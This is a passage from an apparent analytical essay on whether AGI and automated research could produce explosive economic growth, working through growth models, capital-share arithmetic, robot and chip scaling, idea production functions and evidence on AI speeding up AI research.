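Productivity growth rose slowly during the Industrial Revolution, even in Britain. Economic historians once thought that British TFP growth rose from 0.2 percent a year before 1800 to 1.3 percent between 1800 and 1830. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, reports newer estimates that average only 0.3 percent a year for 1780–1830. Crafts argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", not rapid productivity growth.

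These figures support Patel's point that the Industrial Revolution was gradual. But someone using Karpathy's method in 1650 would not have predicted the Industrial Revolution. They would have noticed that printing and ocean-going ships had not made incomes grow steadily, and would have predicted that later technologies wouldn't either.

Karpathy's suspicion of the early records is reasonable. Nobody kept national accounts then, so historians estimate output from scattered records of wages, prices, harvests and population. However, we don't need good records to know that growth was once much slower. At 2 percent a year, income per person rises about 20,000-fold in 500 years. If growth had always been 2 percent, someone who earns $80,000 today would have had an ancestor 500 years ago living on $4 a year in today's money, which is too little to survive on.

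Data quality matters more for explaining why growth sped up. In *The Great Inflection?*, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu favours an explanation associated with the economist Michael Kremer, in which more people have more ideas, and better ideas allow the land to feed more people. Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a field or a plough, so a larger population can improve its technology faster even if each person is no more inventive.

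In the simplest version, people live close to subsistence, so population P is proportional to the level of technology. The growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people who might have ideas. Together these give:

dP/dt = cP²

The growth rate is cP, where c is a constant, so it doubles whenever the population does. If population starts out growing at 0.1 percent a year, the first doubling takes 500 years, the next 250 and the one after that 125. After 1,000 years the formula gives an infinite population.

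This cannot happen, and the model stopped fitting once people in richer countries began having fewer children, because higher output no longer led to faster population growth. Erdil and Besiroglu use a related modern model to explain why growth stopped accelerating in the 20th century. In their model, long-run economic growth should be close to population growth, which has historically reached at most about 3 percent a year. Electricity and computers did not change the growth rate because they did not produce more people to have ideas. AI that could do the work of people would restore the old link, since a richer economy could build more of it.

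This theory would explain both the long acceleration and the steady 2 percent growth that followed it, while Karpathy's argument does not explain both. But the evidence for the theory is thin. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that researchers disagree about how well such models fit the distant past and how far to trust the data. The figures are so rough that it is hard to distinguish a smooth acceleration from two sudden ones, the first after the invention of farming and the second during the Industrial Revolution.

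If growth accelerated smoothly for thousands of years, the steady growth of the 20th century is the exception that needs explaining. If growth rose in a few separate jumps, each may have had its own cause, and someone who expects another jump must show that AI could cause it. Clancy accepts that growth has accelerated before, but observes that economists do not usually attribute those accelerations to a sudden increase in intelligence.

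Clancy and Besiroglu knew the same history but disagreed widely about AI's effect on growth. Each estimated the chance that, if AI did most human work, growth would be at least ten times its 20th-century average for a decade or more. Besiroglu put it at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent.

### Catch-up growth in East Asia

Besiroglu adds Singapore and South Korea to Patel's examples of double-digit growth. These cases show that growth this fast is physically possible, because people built factories, ports, power stations and housing at that speed. They count against the view that construction must always hold growth to a few percent.

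Still, these countries were catching up, and could buy machines that foreign firms had spent decades developing. There is no country 50 years ahead of the United States from which it could import technology. Double-digit growth at the frontier would require people or AIs to invent things about as fast as South Korea adopted them.

Patel's point that these places had little capital avoids part of this problem, because a shortage of capital can cause fast growth without copying anyone. In a Cobb-Douglas economy with α at 0.4, a country with a tenth as much capital per worker as another, and the same technology, earns about four times the return on each new machine. If AGI suddenly supplied billions more workers, the whole world would be short of capital in the same way, and returns on investment would be very high until the capital stock caught up.

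Some forecasts assume growth of 30 percent a year, which FAI calls unprecedented even for developing countries that are catching up rapidly.

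## Replacing labour with capital, and why the capital share matters

Growth that comes from adding machines, as some of East Asia's did, slows when there are too few workers to use them. AI that could run the machines would remove this limit, so output could keep rising for as long as people kept investing.

Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative once it lets capital replace labour well enough to drive growth on its own. They expect growth to accelerate radically under almost any standard assumptions. The size of the acceleration depends on a few numbers, and for some plausible values growth hardly changes.

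### The capital share as a multiplier

In the Cobb-Douglas function, growth rates add up:

growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L

Suppose the number of workers is constant, so the last term is zero and growth in output is also growth per worker. If people save a constant fraction of output, capital and output must grow at the same rate in the long run. If capital grew faster, each machine would bring in less output and therefore less saving, and the growth of capital would slow until the two rates matched. Calling the common rate g gives:

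g = growth of A + αg, so g = (growth of A) / (1 − α)

The fraction 1/(1 − α) is a multiplier equal to 1 + α + α² + …, because extra output funds extra capital, which raises output again, and so on.

AI could raise α by taking over tasks. If buyers spend a fixed share of their money on each task, α is the share that goes to tasks machines do. (If tasks are harder to substitute for one another than this, the ones left to people hold back output more.)

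The table shows what happens if α jumps overnight from 0.4 to a higher value, with no immediate change in output. It assumes that TFP grows by 1 percent a year, people save 25 percent of output, and 5 percent of the capital stock wears out each year. Yearly output is initially 0.29 times the capital stock, so the capital stock is worth about three and a half years of output.

| α | Long-run growth | Growth at first | After 20 years | After 50 years |
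|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.5% |

The long-run column rises steeply with the capital share, but a higher share also means the economy takes longer to reach those values. To grow at 10 percent a year while saving a quarter of its output, an economy needs 0.6 units of output per unit of capital, about twice the starting figure. With TFP growing by only 1 percent a year, reaching that ratio takes generations. The ratio of capital to output moves halfway to its long-run value in 17 years when α is 0.4, and in 46 years when α is 0.9.

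The last row matches an example from Trammell and Korinek, in which machines can do all the work but land and other natural resources still earn 5 percent of income. They calculate that automation would raise the capital share from 33 to 95 percent and increase long-run growth more than tenfold. Their calculation is correct, but growth would reach only 6.5 percent after 50 years. For this route to produce double-digit growth within a few decades, something else must change too. TFP could grow faster, people could save more, or automation could make each unit of capital much more productive from the start.

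### When machines can do every job

Now suppose AI and robots can do all work, including physical work, and ignore natural resources. Every input is then something the economy can build. Doubling the number of factories and the number of robots that run them doubles output, however many there already are. Diminishing returns disappear, and the production function becomes:

Y = BK

K now includes the machines that replace workers, and B is the yearly output of one unit of capital. Trammell and Korinek describe it as "how many machines a machine can build per year". If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year, capital grows by sBK − δK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, which is also the growth rate of output:

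g = sB − δ

With s at 0.25, δ at 0.05 and B at its current value of about 0.29, growth is 0.0725 − 0.05, or about 2 percent a year. In this economy machines have replaced every worker, but output grows no faster than it does today. Unlike today, investment alone keeps output growing, without any rise in productivity.

For 30 percent growth, B must be 1.4. Each machine must then produce output worth its own cost in under nine months, compared with almost three and a half years at today's B.

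| Growth per year | B needed if people save 25% | Time for capital to produce its own cost | B needed if people save 50% | Time for capital to produce its own cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.28 | 43 months | 0.14 | 86 months |
| 10% | 0.6 | 20 months | 0.3 | 40 months |
| 30% | 1.4 | 9 months | 0.7 | 17 months |
| 100% | 4.2 | 3 months | 2.1 | 6 months |

The starting value of B is uncertain because economists count capital in different ways. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion. Dividing a GDP of $29 trillion by this gives a B of 0.41, which would mean growth of about 5 percent, faster than today but far from explosive.

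However, B would probably change. The United States has about 165 million workers, and investment cannot currently buy more. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware for an AI that does one person's work might cost about $15,000. At that price, doubling the workforce would cost about $2.5 trillion, less than 4 percent of their figure for the capital stock. With a labour share of 0.6, doubling the workforce would raise output by about 52 percent. Output per unit of capital would then be much higher, because capital would include AI workers that cost very little relative to what they produce.

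Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap an AI worker must be for growth to exceed 30 percent a year without any technical progress. With a labour share of 0.7, each worker must cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save. If people save 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000, so the paper's hardware estimate of $15,000 only just meets that limit. If an AI worker also needed a $30,000 robot body, the total cost would be $45,000 and people would have to save about 43 percent.

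The $15,000 comes from dividing an estimate of the human brain's computing power by the price of computation. Plausible estimates of that power span four orders of magnitude, so we can't conclude from the figure that AI workers will be cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that depreciation is far below 30 percent a year, which may be optimistic for chips. If a fifth of all capital wore out each year, 30 percent growth in the Y = BK model with saving at 25 percent would need a B of 2 instead of 1.4.

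### Why full automation does not settle the growth rate

Trammell and Korinek conclude that growth would speed up, with two exceptions. Growth could stay slow if people save almost nothing, or if B is so low that capital reproduces slowly. Today's B is low enough for the second exception to apply, so much of the disagreement over AGI and growth is about the size of B rather than whether machines can replace workers.

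If B also grows, the growth rate keeps rising, because each improvement increases how quickly all future machines can be used to make more machines. Starting from 0.29, B would take nearly 160 years to reach 1.4 if it rose by 1 percent a year, but only 32 years if it rose by 5 percent. AI that automates research would make a large difference here by making B grow faster.

An early model by the economist Robin Hanson shows how much depends on this assumption. Machines in the model can do human work from the start but are at first too expensive. Trammell and Korinek report that output grows by 4.3 percent a year until machines become cheaper than workers, and by 45 percent a year afterwards. But Hanson assumed that the cost of effective capital would halve every two years, which is roughly the historical pace for computer chips and far too fast for buildings or power lines.

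AI doesn't have to replace workers perfectly for capital to drive growth. In the CES model, σ only has to rise above 1. Trammell and Korinek explain this using a model by the economist William Nordhaus, in which long-run growth depends on the growth rate of effective labour and the rate at which capital could grow on its own. The slower of the two sets long-run growth when σ is below 1, and the faster one does when σ is above 1. If capital could grow on its own at only 2 percent, crossing this threshold would not change much.

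Consumption may grow quickly even if machines can replace people only in building other machines. Suppose robots can make more robots and factories without people, but consumer goods still need human labour, with Cobb-Douglas production and an α of 0.4. If capital grows by 30 percent a year, consumption grows by about 11 percent, and workers keep 60 percent of the income from making consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek consider this possible but put it aside because it requires σ to be exactly 1 in making consumer goods. If σ were below 1, the shortage of labour would eventually hold consumption back.

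Philip Trammell has separately argued that theory cannot determine what full automation would do to GDP. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of individual goods, weighted by spending on each. If people come to spend most of their money on new goods whose production grows slowly, GDP can grow slowly even if output of every older good grows extremely fast. Trammell still thinks advanced enough AI would probably push growth above the 10 percent or so a year that East Asian countries reached while catching up.

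### A hundred million AI workers

Cunningham models AI more directly, as additional workers. He starts with 100 million AIs, each equivalent to one person, and doubles their number every year. The starting number is roughly how many AI chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 he expects to exist in 2030. He assumes that all the AIs work in the United States, where the labour share is two-thirds.

He mistakenly writes in his draft that GDP will grow by a third each year if the effective labour supply doubles each year. In the Cobb-Douglas function, doubling labour multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, so GDP grows by 59 percent even if capital does not grow.

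At first, however, total labour does not double, because people are still most of the workforce. With 165 million human workers and 100 million AIs, the total is 265 million. A year later it is 365 million, only 38 percent more, and output rises by 24 percent. The table continues the example. In the last column, ordinary capital also grows, with the same saving and depreciation as before and B at 0.29 before the AIs arrive.

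| Years after the first 100 million | AIs | Growth that year, capital fixed | Growth that year, capital growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 million | 24% | 26% |
| 2 | 400 million | 34% | 37% |
| 3 | 800 million | 43% | 48% |
| 5 | 3.2 billion | 54% | 65% |
| 10 | 102 billion | 59% | 91% |

Cunningham's correct figure is therefore too high for the first year, and his mistaken one happens to be about right for the second. He also says that GDP would "pretty soon" be roughly doubling every year. In this calculation, growth takes about a decade to reach that rate, and by then output is about 180 times its level before the AIs arrived.

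The price of an AI worker matters here too, although Cunningham's version of the calculation leaves it out by assuming that the number of AIs doubles every year. At $15,000 each, the second 100 million AIs would cost about 4 percent of a year's output, which is easily affordable. But the 51 billion added in the tenth year would cost about 28 percent of the previous year's output, on top of the quarter that already goes into ordinary capital. At $100,000 each, even the second 100 million would cost a quarter of output.

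Counting chips also leaves out robots, without which 100 million chips can only do the work of Cognitive AGI. But the first-year figure of 24 percent assumes that the AIs can work wherever the economy needs them, including on building sites and in hospitals.

Cunningham raises another objection himself. When he worked on the economics of AI at OpenAI, he estimated the value of artificial labour from the demand for online labour, which is only a small part of the economy. If firms do not hire many more people online at today's low wages, perhaps they would not want hundreds of millions of AIs either. He now thinks demand is limited by the quality of the labour on offer, since many people do well-paid jobs over the internet. That seems right for AGI, which he defines as AI that can do any job, including the well-paid ones. The objection is stronger against forecasts based on less capable systems.

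### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Cunningham looks at what happens once machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also simulate the years before that. In their model, work consists of many small tasks that vary in complexity, and machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The tasks are complements, with σ = 0.5.

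In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, so they never take over all of them, and output grows by about 2 percent a year. In the baseline AGI scenario they take over the last task after 20 years, and in the aggressive scenario after five. Once machines can do every task, growth settles at 18 percent a year.

The 18 percent comes from Y = BK with B at 0.5 and depreciation at 10 percent. Korinek and Suh do not fix the saving rate in advance. Households compare the return on capital with their own impatience and with their wish to keep consumption steady over time, which leads to a long-run growth rate of:

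g = (B − ρ − δ) / η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18

Here ρ is the yearly rate at which households discount the future, and η measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. To grow this fast, they must save 56 percent of output, since 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.18. If they saved 25 percent, growth would be only 2.5 percent.

Korinek and Suh's starting values imply that a unit of capital already produces about 0.46 units of output before the transition, so B barely rises. The return on an extra unit of capital, before depreciation, rises much more, from about 16 percent a year to 50 percent. Before automation, an extra machine adds little because there are too few people to do the tasks it can't do, but afterwards it adds as much as any other machine. Households respond by saving more than half of output, up from about a quarter, and this extra saving causes most of the acceleration in growth.

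Other values of η lead to very different results, even though the technology is the same. With η at 4, households save 38 percent of output and growth is 9 percent. With η at 1, they save 92 percent and growth is 36 percent.

Trammell and Korinek say that the saving rate could rise or fall. It could rise because automation shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more on average. But in some models it falls because the owners are mostly retired people who want to spend their wealth. Saving half of output is high by historical standards, though a 40 percent annual return on capital after depreciation has no historical precedent.

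In Korinek and Suh's model, the immediate gain in output from automation is surprisingly small. If machines could suddenly do everything but the capital stock were still at its starting level, output would rise by about 31 percent, while wages would fall by almost two-thirds. The large gains come later, as capital accumulates, because at first there would not be enough machines to do much more than people already do.

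Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario shows the same delay. AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, but some always remain for people. Wages collapse at first because so many workers compete with machines at the same tasks. After about nine years, the economy has built enough machines to make labour scarce again, and wages start to rise.

They also add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earns 10 percent of income. Growth then eventually stops unless productivity keeps rising. But this can take a long time, because a tenfold increase in capital lowers output per unit of capital by only about 21 percent. If the resource's share is 5 percent, which Trammell and Korinek consider an upper limit for natural resources today, the drop is 11 percent.

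### How fast could machines reproduce?

Whether B would be closer to 0.3 or to 1.4 is partly an engineering question. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, answers it with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Combined with data on each industry's equipment and buildings, the tables show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to build more steelworks, power stations and machine factories. Binder replaces the workers in this model with robots and chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow.

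Binder estimates that physical output could double about once a year if the economy reinvested everything, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. If it reinvested a quarter, output would double roughly every 40 months, which is growth of about 23 percent a year. Binder does not try to convert these figures for physical output into GDP.

This is much faster than 2 percent, even though Binder assumes no new technology apart from the AI and robots. One reason is that the fastest-growing economy would produce mainly machinery, metals and energy, and few of the houses, shops and offices that make up much of today's capital stock. Another is that robots can keep factories running through the night. A more technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, gives a growth rate equivalent to doubling in under 11 months when factories run as they would in a national emergency. Doubling would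 take just over two years if factories kept their current hours and robots and computing cost ten times the central estimate.

A tenfold increase in the price of robots and computing matters much less in Binder's model than in Erdil and Besiroglu's. In their Cobb-Douglas model, very cheap AI workers can substitute for equipment, so output per unit of capital rises without limit as the workers get cheaper. Binder's industries need equipment and labour in fixed proportions, so even free labour could not raise output until more factories were built. This assumption is too rigid over long periods, since firms would redesign production around cheap robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* allows for some of this redesign and finds doubling times of four to eight months. But fixed proportions are probably more realistic for the first few years, and they suggest that extremely cheap AI would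 not by itself produce extremely fast growth.

Estimates based on how quickly a robot pays for itself are easier to follow but also easier to misread. Binder supposes that a $30,000 robot replaces labour worth $30 an hour, around the clock, in which case it earns back its price in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a $100,000 robot that does the work of five employees on $50,000 a year each, and so pays for itself in under six months.

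These calculations use today's wages, which are high because labour is scarce. As robots multiply, the value of an hour's work falls and the payback time gets longer. A robot that earns its price in six weeks also can't build a copy of itself in six weeks, because the copy needs metal, motors and a factory. The payback time shows how eager investors would be to buy the first robots, but not how fast the economy could grow once robots were common.

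*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also estimates how fast automated factories could multiply. If a group of factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years, and three-quarters of all factories do this while the rest make other things, the total doubles about every two and a half years. It grows 32 percent a year, just above the threshold for explosive growth. The paper cites fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, as evidence that complex things can reproduce far faster. But factories have to wait for their suppliers, whereas fruit flies eat food that is already there.

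The fastest rates would also apply only after a transition. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* points out that today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to switch to maximum growth at once. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and then again in another two.

Robot numbers are growing from a low base. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, the last doubling of the world's robots took six years, whereas robots that built each other might double their numbers in about a year. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* estimates that firms made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that pace, yearly production would take a little under five years to pass 10 million, which is still only about 6 percent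 of the number of workers in the United States.

Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If AI software became as efficient as the brain, they calculate, the stock of these chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. However, neither chips nor humanoid robots reproduce themselves yet. Their makers can double production this quickly because they are small compared with the rest of the economy and can draw workers, steel and electricity from it, which the economy as a whole cannot do.

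## Automating research

How fast machines can build more machines depends on technology, and the calculations so far have mostly kept technology fixed or let it improve at a steady pace. If AI can also do research, better technology lets the economy build more AI researchers, who improve the technology further. Whether growth then keeps accelerating depends mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

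### The idea production function

Growth economists describe research with an idea production function, which turns research effort into better technology:

growth of A = ν R^λ A^(φ−1)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and ν is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, progress is only 41 percent faster, because some of the researchers work on the same ideas.

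The other exponent, φ, describes how existing technology affects the search for new ideas. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate indefinitely. If φ is below 1, their work produces slower growth as technology advances, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. With φ at −2, doubling A cuts the growth rate to an eighth unless research effort rises.

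For growth to stay constant, R^λ must rise as fast as A^(1−φ), which gives:

growth of A = r × growth of R, where r = λ/(1−φ)

Along a path of steady growth, the return to research, r, is the number of times technology doubles each time research effort doubles.

When people do all the research and a constant share of them are researchers, R grows only as fast as the population. In the long run, technology then grows at r times the rate of population growth. This is Charles Jones's 1995 model. Economists call it semi-endogenous because growth comes from deliberate research, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model does not explain.

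### How fast ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) estimates that US research effort must double every 13 years. Summarising the result in an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell said that research effort had to grow three times as fast as productivity over the last century. This puts r at about one-third. Doubling every 13 years means growth of 5.5 percent a year, and a third of that is 1.8 percent, close to the familiar 2 percent.

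If research effort grew only as fast as a population growing by 1 percent a year, productivity growth would eventually fall to a third of a percent. It has been faster because researchers have become a larger share of the workforce, which can't continue for ever. In this model, growth would therefore slow from 2 percent without AI or some other new source of research effort.

With r at one-third, a single large increase in research effort would speed up growth only for a while. Suppose technology is growing by 2 percent a year when AI multiplies research effort by ten, and effort then stays at the new level. With λ at 1, growth jumps to 20 percent and falls back to 2 percent within 15 years. By then technology is about 2.2 times its starting level, so growth has averaged about 5 percent a year. If λ were lower and r unchanged, the same gain would take longer.

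In models of this kind, progress can speed up without limit as researchers are added. Trammell thinks this is wrong, because engineers can only improve an assembly line so much in five minutes, however many of them there are. But people are slow to share what they know, and AI may be much better at this if many small minds can become one large one.

Trammell also cites work by James Bessen and a co-author that disputes that ideas are getting harder to find. They think new research increasingly takes business from earlier research and adds less to output. Trammell's example is Amazon, which might spend billions on logistics to win customers who would have been almost as happy at Walmart. In the statistics, this would look the same as ideas getting harder to find. If Bessen is right, automating research could produce many more inventions without raising output nearly as much.

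### When output buys researchers

A richer economy cannot quickly produce more human researchers, but it can buy more computers. Suppose AI does all research, the economy spends a constant share of output on it, and the capital and labour that make other goods stay fixed. Output and research effort then both rise in proportion to A. Substituting A for R in the idea production function shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1).

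Growth accelerates if this exponent is above zero, or equivalently if r is above 1. This requires each doubling of research effort to improve technology enough to produce more than one further doubling of effort. The table shows three cases with λ at 1, all starting from 2 percent growth.

| r | φ | Growth after technology has doubled once | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
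| 1/3 | −2 | 0.5% | 75 years | 300 years | 1,200 years |
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.8% | 29 years | 21 years | 15 years |

In the first case, which uses Bloom and colleagues' estimate, growth fades even though AI does all the research. In the last, each doubling comes so much faster than the one before that technology becomes infinite after 100 years.

Acceleration is easier when capital can accumulate. The capital multiplier, 1/(1−α), increases the gain from better technology, so the condition becomes r/(1−α) > 1. With r at one-third and α at 0.4, the left side is 0.56. Growth would accelerate only if α exceeded two-thirds, so machines would also have to take over much of ordinary production. This fits Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automating research would speed up the transformation but might not produce it alone.

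Growth may explode even if machines do only some of the research, according to Aghion, Jones and Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If machines do a fraction m of research tasks, the condition for this, in simplified form, is m × r/(1−α) > 1. With half of all tasks automated in both research and production, growth explodes if r is 2, but not if r is one-third.

This version assumes Cobb-Douglas production. Aghion and colleagues think it is more natural to treat research tasks as complements, with σ below 1. If σ were above 1, accumulating research equipment would make growth explode even without further automation, and this has not happened.

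With σ below 1, automating some research tasks once raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. But if machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks every year, growth can be permanently higher, because the same people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With σ at 0.5, automating 5 percent of the remaining tasks each year works like adding 10 percent more researchers each year, provided that the research input from machines grows at least as fast. With r at one-third, this adds about 3 percentage points to productivity growth, which would be a huge change from the past century but far short of explosive growth.

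### The software loop inside AI laboratories

AI companies could have a much shorter feedback loop of their own. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how better AI expands the research workforce, which then builds still better AI. If researchers make a model twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it, without anyone having to build a factory first.

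With the number of chips fixed, the condition for acceleration is again r > 1, but r is now the return to research on AI software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms gives an r of 1.07, about three times the figure for the economy as a whole. Software could therefore keep improving faster and faster under conditions in which ordinary technology could not.

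However, 1.07 is barely above the threshold, and estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. The prices of open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, suggest a 3.2-fold improvement each year, which would put r at 1.36. Another estimate, which counts only innovations that help models of every size, is a 2.6-fold improvement over 11 years, which would put r at about 0.1.

Efficiency is also not enough by itself. Tadepalli argues that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. AI must therefore also become able to do more kinds of research tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back research. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and the AI workforce does not grow.

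Tadepalli estimates AI capability from the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Each doubling of this length automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. By this measure the return is 3.45, well above the required 1. The 60 percent estimate comes from only 96 software and research tasks, and Tadepalli's range for it is about 30 to 73 percent.

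In simulations that vary all the inputs, both conditions hold 49 percent of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, which is a more robust result. The past data also come from years when companies were buying many more chips, which may have made researchers look more productive than they would be with a fixed supply.

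Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that models based on efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Since AI could also work on becoming smarter, Ord considers these models something of a lower bound. But they can also be too optimistic, because they ignore how long each round of improvement takes. If each generation of AI took at least three months to build and was at most twice as efficient as the last, efficiency could rise at most 16-fold a year. Growth can approach infinity at a particular date only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero.

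### Chips for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. If each promising idea needs a large experiment, a million extra AI researchers will mostly wait for the same chips. If they can choose better experiments by thinking carefully, or learn enough from small ones, they may not need many more chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and computing power. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires r > 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort, just as a fixed number of workers caps output. An explosion would then require φ to be above 1, so that every discovery made further progress easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because human researchers alone could then set off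 an explosion.

They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and in the first version of their model, the companies' response implies that σ is 2.58. On this estimate, labour could easily replace computing power.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. As the best models grew, experiments near full size became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

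Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because their only figure was for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

In their model, getting better at learning from small experiments would raise the limit. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. One such improvement would raise the limit without removing it, but AI that kept improving in this way could keep raising it.

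### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An index of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

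METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, the estimate is much better evidence than a company's own statistics on how much code its AI writes, because it measures the improvement in the models.

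The finding is compatible with r above or below 1, because progress can speed up for years and then slow again, as in the example of a tenfold increase in research effort. A clearer test would be whether progress kept accelerating with a constant number of staff and chips, but AI companies are unlikely to stop hiring and buying chips.

### From better software to a larger economy

Even a self-sustaining software loop would not necessarily make GDP grow much faster. Aghion and colleagues consider a superintelligence that improves itself without limit in an economy that still needs physical work. Its direct effect on output could be modest. To make output explode, it would also have to make physical work far more productive, for example by inventing better machines.

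*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this with an innovation network, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. The model has a technological feedback loop between fields of research and an economic one in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

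A simplified example with two fields, software and chips, shows why the connections matter. The number of AI researchers a company can run for a given amount of money is proportional to software efficiency times chip performance. If r is 0.6 in each field, either loop would fade out by itself. But if research effort doubles in both, software efficiency and chip performance each improve by 0.6 doublings, which together produce 1.2 doublings of AI researchers, so progress accelerates. The economic loop adds to this, because a richer economy can buy more chips, which also loosens the limit on experiments.

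Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors only 5 percent automated, the model reached a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. They found that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough.

The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it does not predict when an explosion will happen. Infinite growth is also impossible, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes such a singularity will occur. The model is better read as predicting that growth would accelerate quickly until something the model leaves out limited it. For chips, one such limit could be the time needed to design a new generation and build a factory for it.

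Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that the software feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent. It gives odds of 65 percent for the loop that improves chip technology and 80 percent for the loop that produces more chips. All three figures are subjective judgements. The chip production loop is the most likely to work but probably also the slowest, since producing more chips eventually takes more factories.

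Much of the disagreement is about how much AI would speed up research outside computing. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, studies how a laboratory or firm can make the most progress with a fixed budget. In his model, people can do every research task, but machines (microscopes as well as AI) can do only some. Progress depends on the share of tasks machines can do, how well machines do those tasks, and how strongly the other tasks hold back the project.

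For a small improvement, the gain depends on the machines' share of research spending. If machines account for 30 percent, making them 10 percent more productive speeds up progress by about 3 percent. Each further improvement adds less. With σ at 0.5, even machines that were infinitely good at the same tasks would only about double the pace. If machines already accounted for 90 percent of spending, the same improvement would make progress 100 times as fast. Extending AI to the tasks people still do may therefore matter more than improving it at the tasks it already does.

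This share is likely to vary a lot between fields. AI can write and test most software on a computer, but a new cancer drug has to be tested in cells, animals and people. Jones puts research and development at only about 3 percent of the economy, so spending on it could rise a lot if AI made it more productive, but spending more on a drug trial would not make patients respond to the drug any sooner.

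Some limits would remain even if machines did every research task. Aghion and colleagues grant that AI could overcome one reason ideas get harder to find, which is that a person can master only a small part of what is already known. But they write that if researchers have used up the easy discoveries, AI "would not change what is in the pond". They also point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times as fast since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient and face physical limits.

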